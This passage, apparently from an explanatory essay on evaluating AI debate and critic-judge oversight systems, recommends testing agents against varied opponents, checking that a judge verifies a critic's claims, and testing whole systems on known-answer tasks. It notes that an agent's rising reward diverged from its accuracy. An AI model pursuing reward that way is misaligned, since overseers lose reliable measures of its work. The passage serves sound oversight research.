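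Engineers should also test each component against opponents other than the one it trained with. When two components learn together, a steady win rate may mean that both have stopped improving or that both are changing at the same pace. To tell which, Kenton and colleagues paired each version of Alice with slightly earlier and later versions of Bob, and found that both had mostly stopped improving before the midpoint of training. Varying the opponent helps here for the same reason it helps an observer learn a player's payoffs. Engineers should test the judge too. Elasky and colleagues propose checking before deployment that the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and that the judge still verifies what the critic tells it.

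Engineers still need to test the whole system on its intended task, with the same division of work and permissions it will have in use. Results for a single agent on sepsis would have been a poor guide to the team's performance, and Alice's rising reward an even worse guide to her accuracy. The test needs cases with known answers, so for questions that nobody can answer yet, engineers have to use similar questions that somebody can. It is still unclear whether debate's success in mathematics carries over to subjects where wrong answers are harder to expose.
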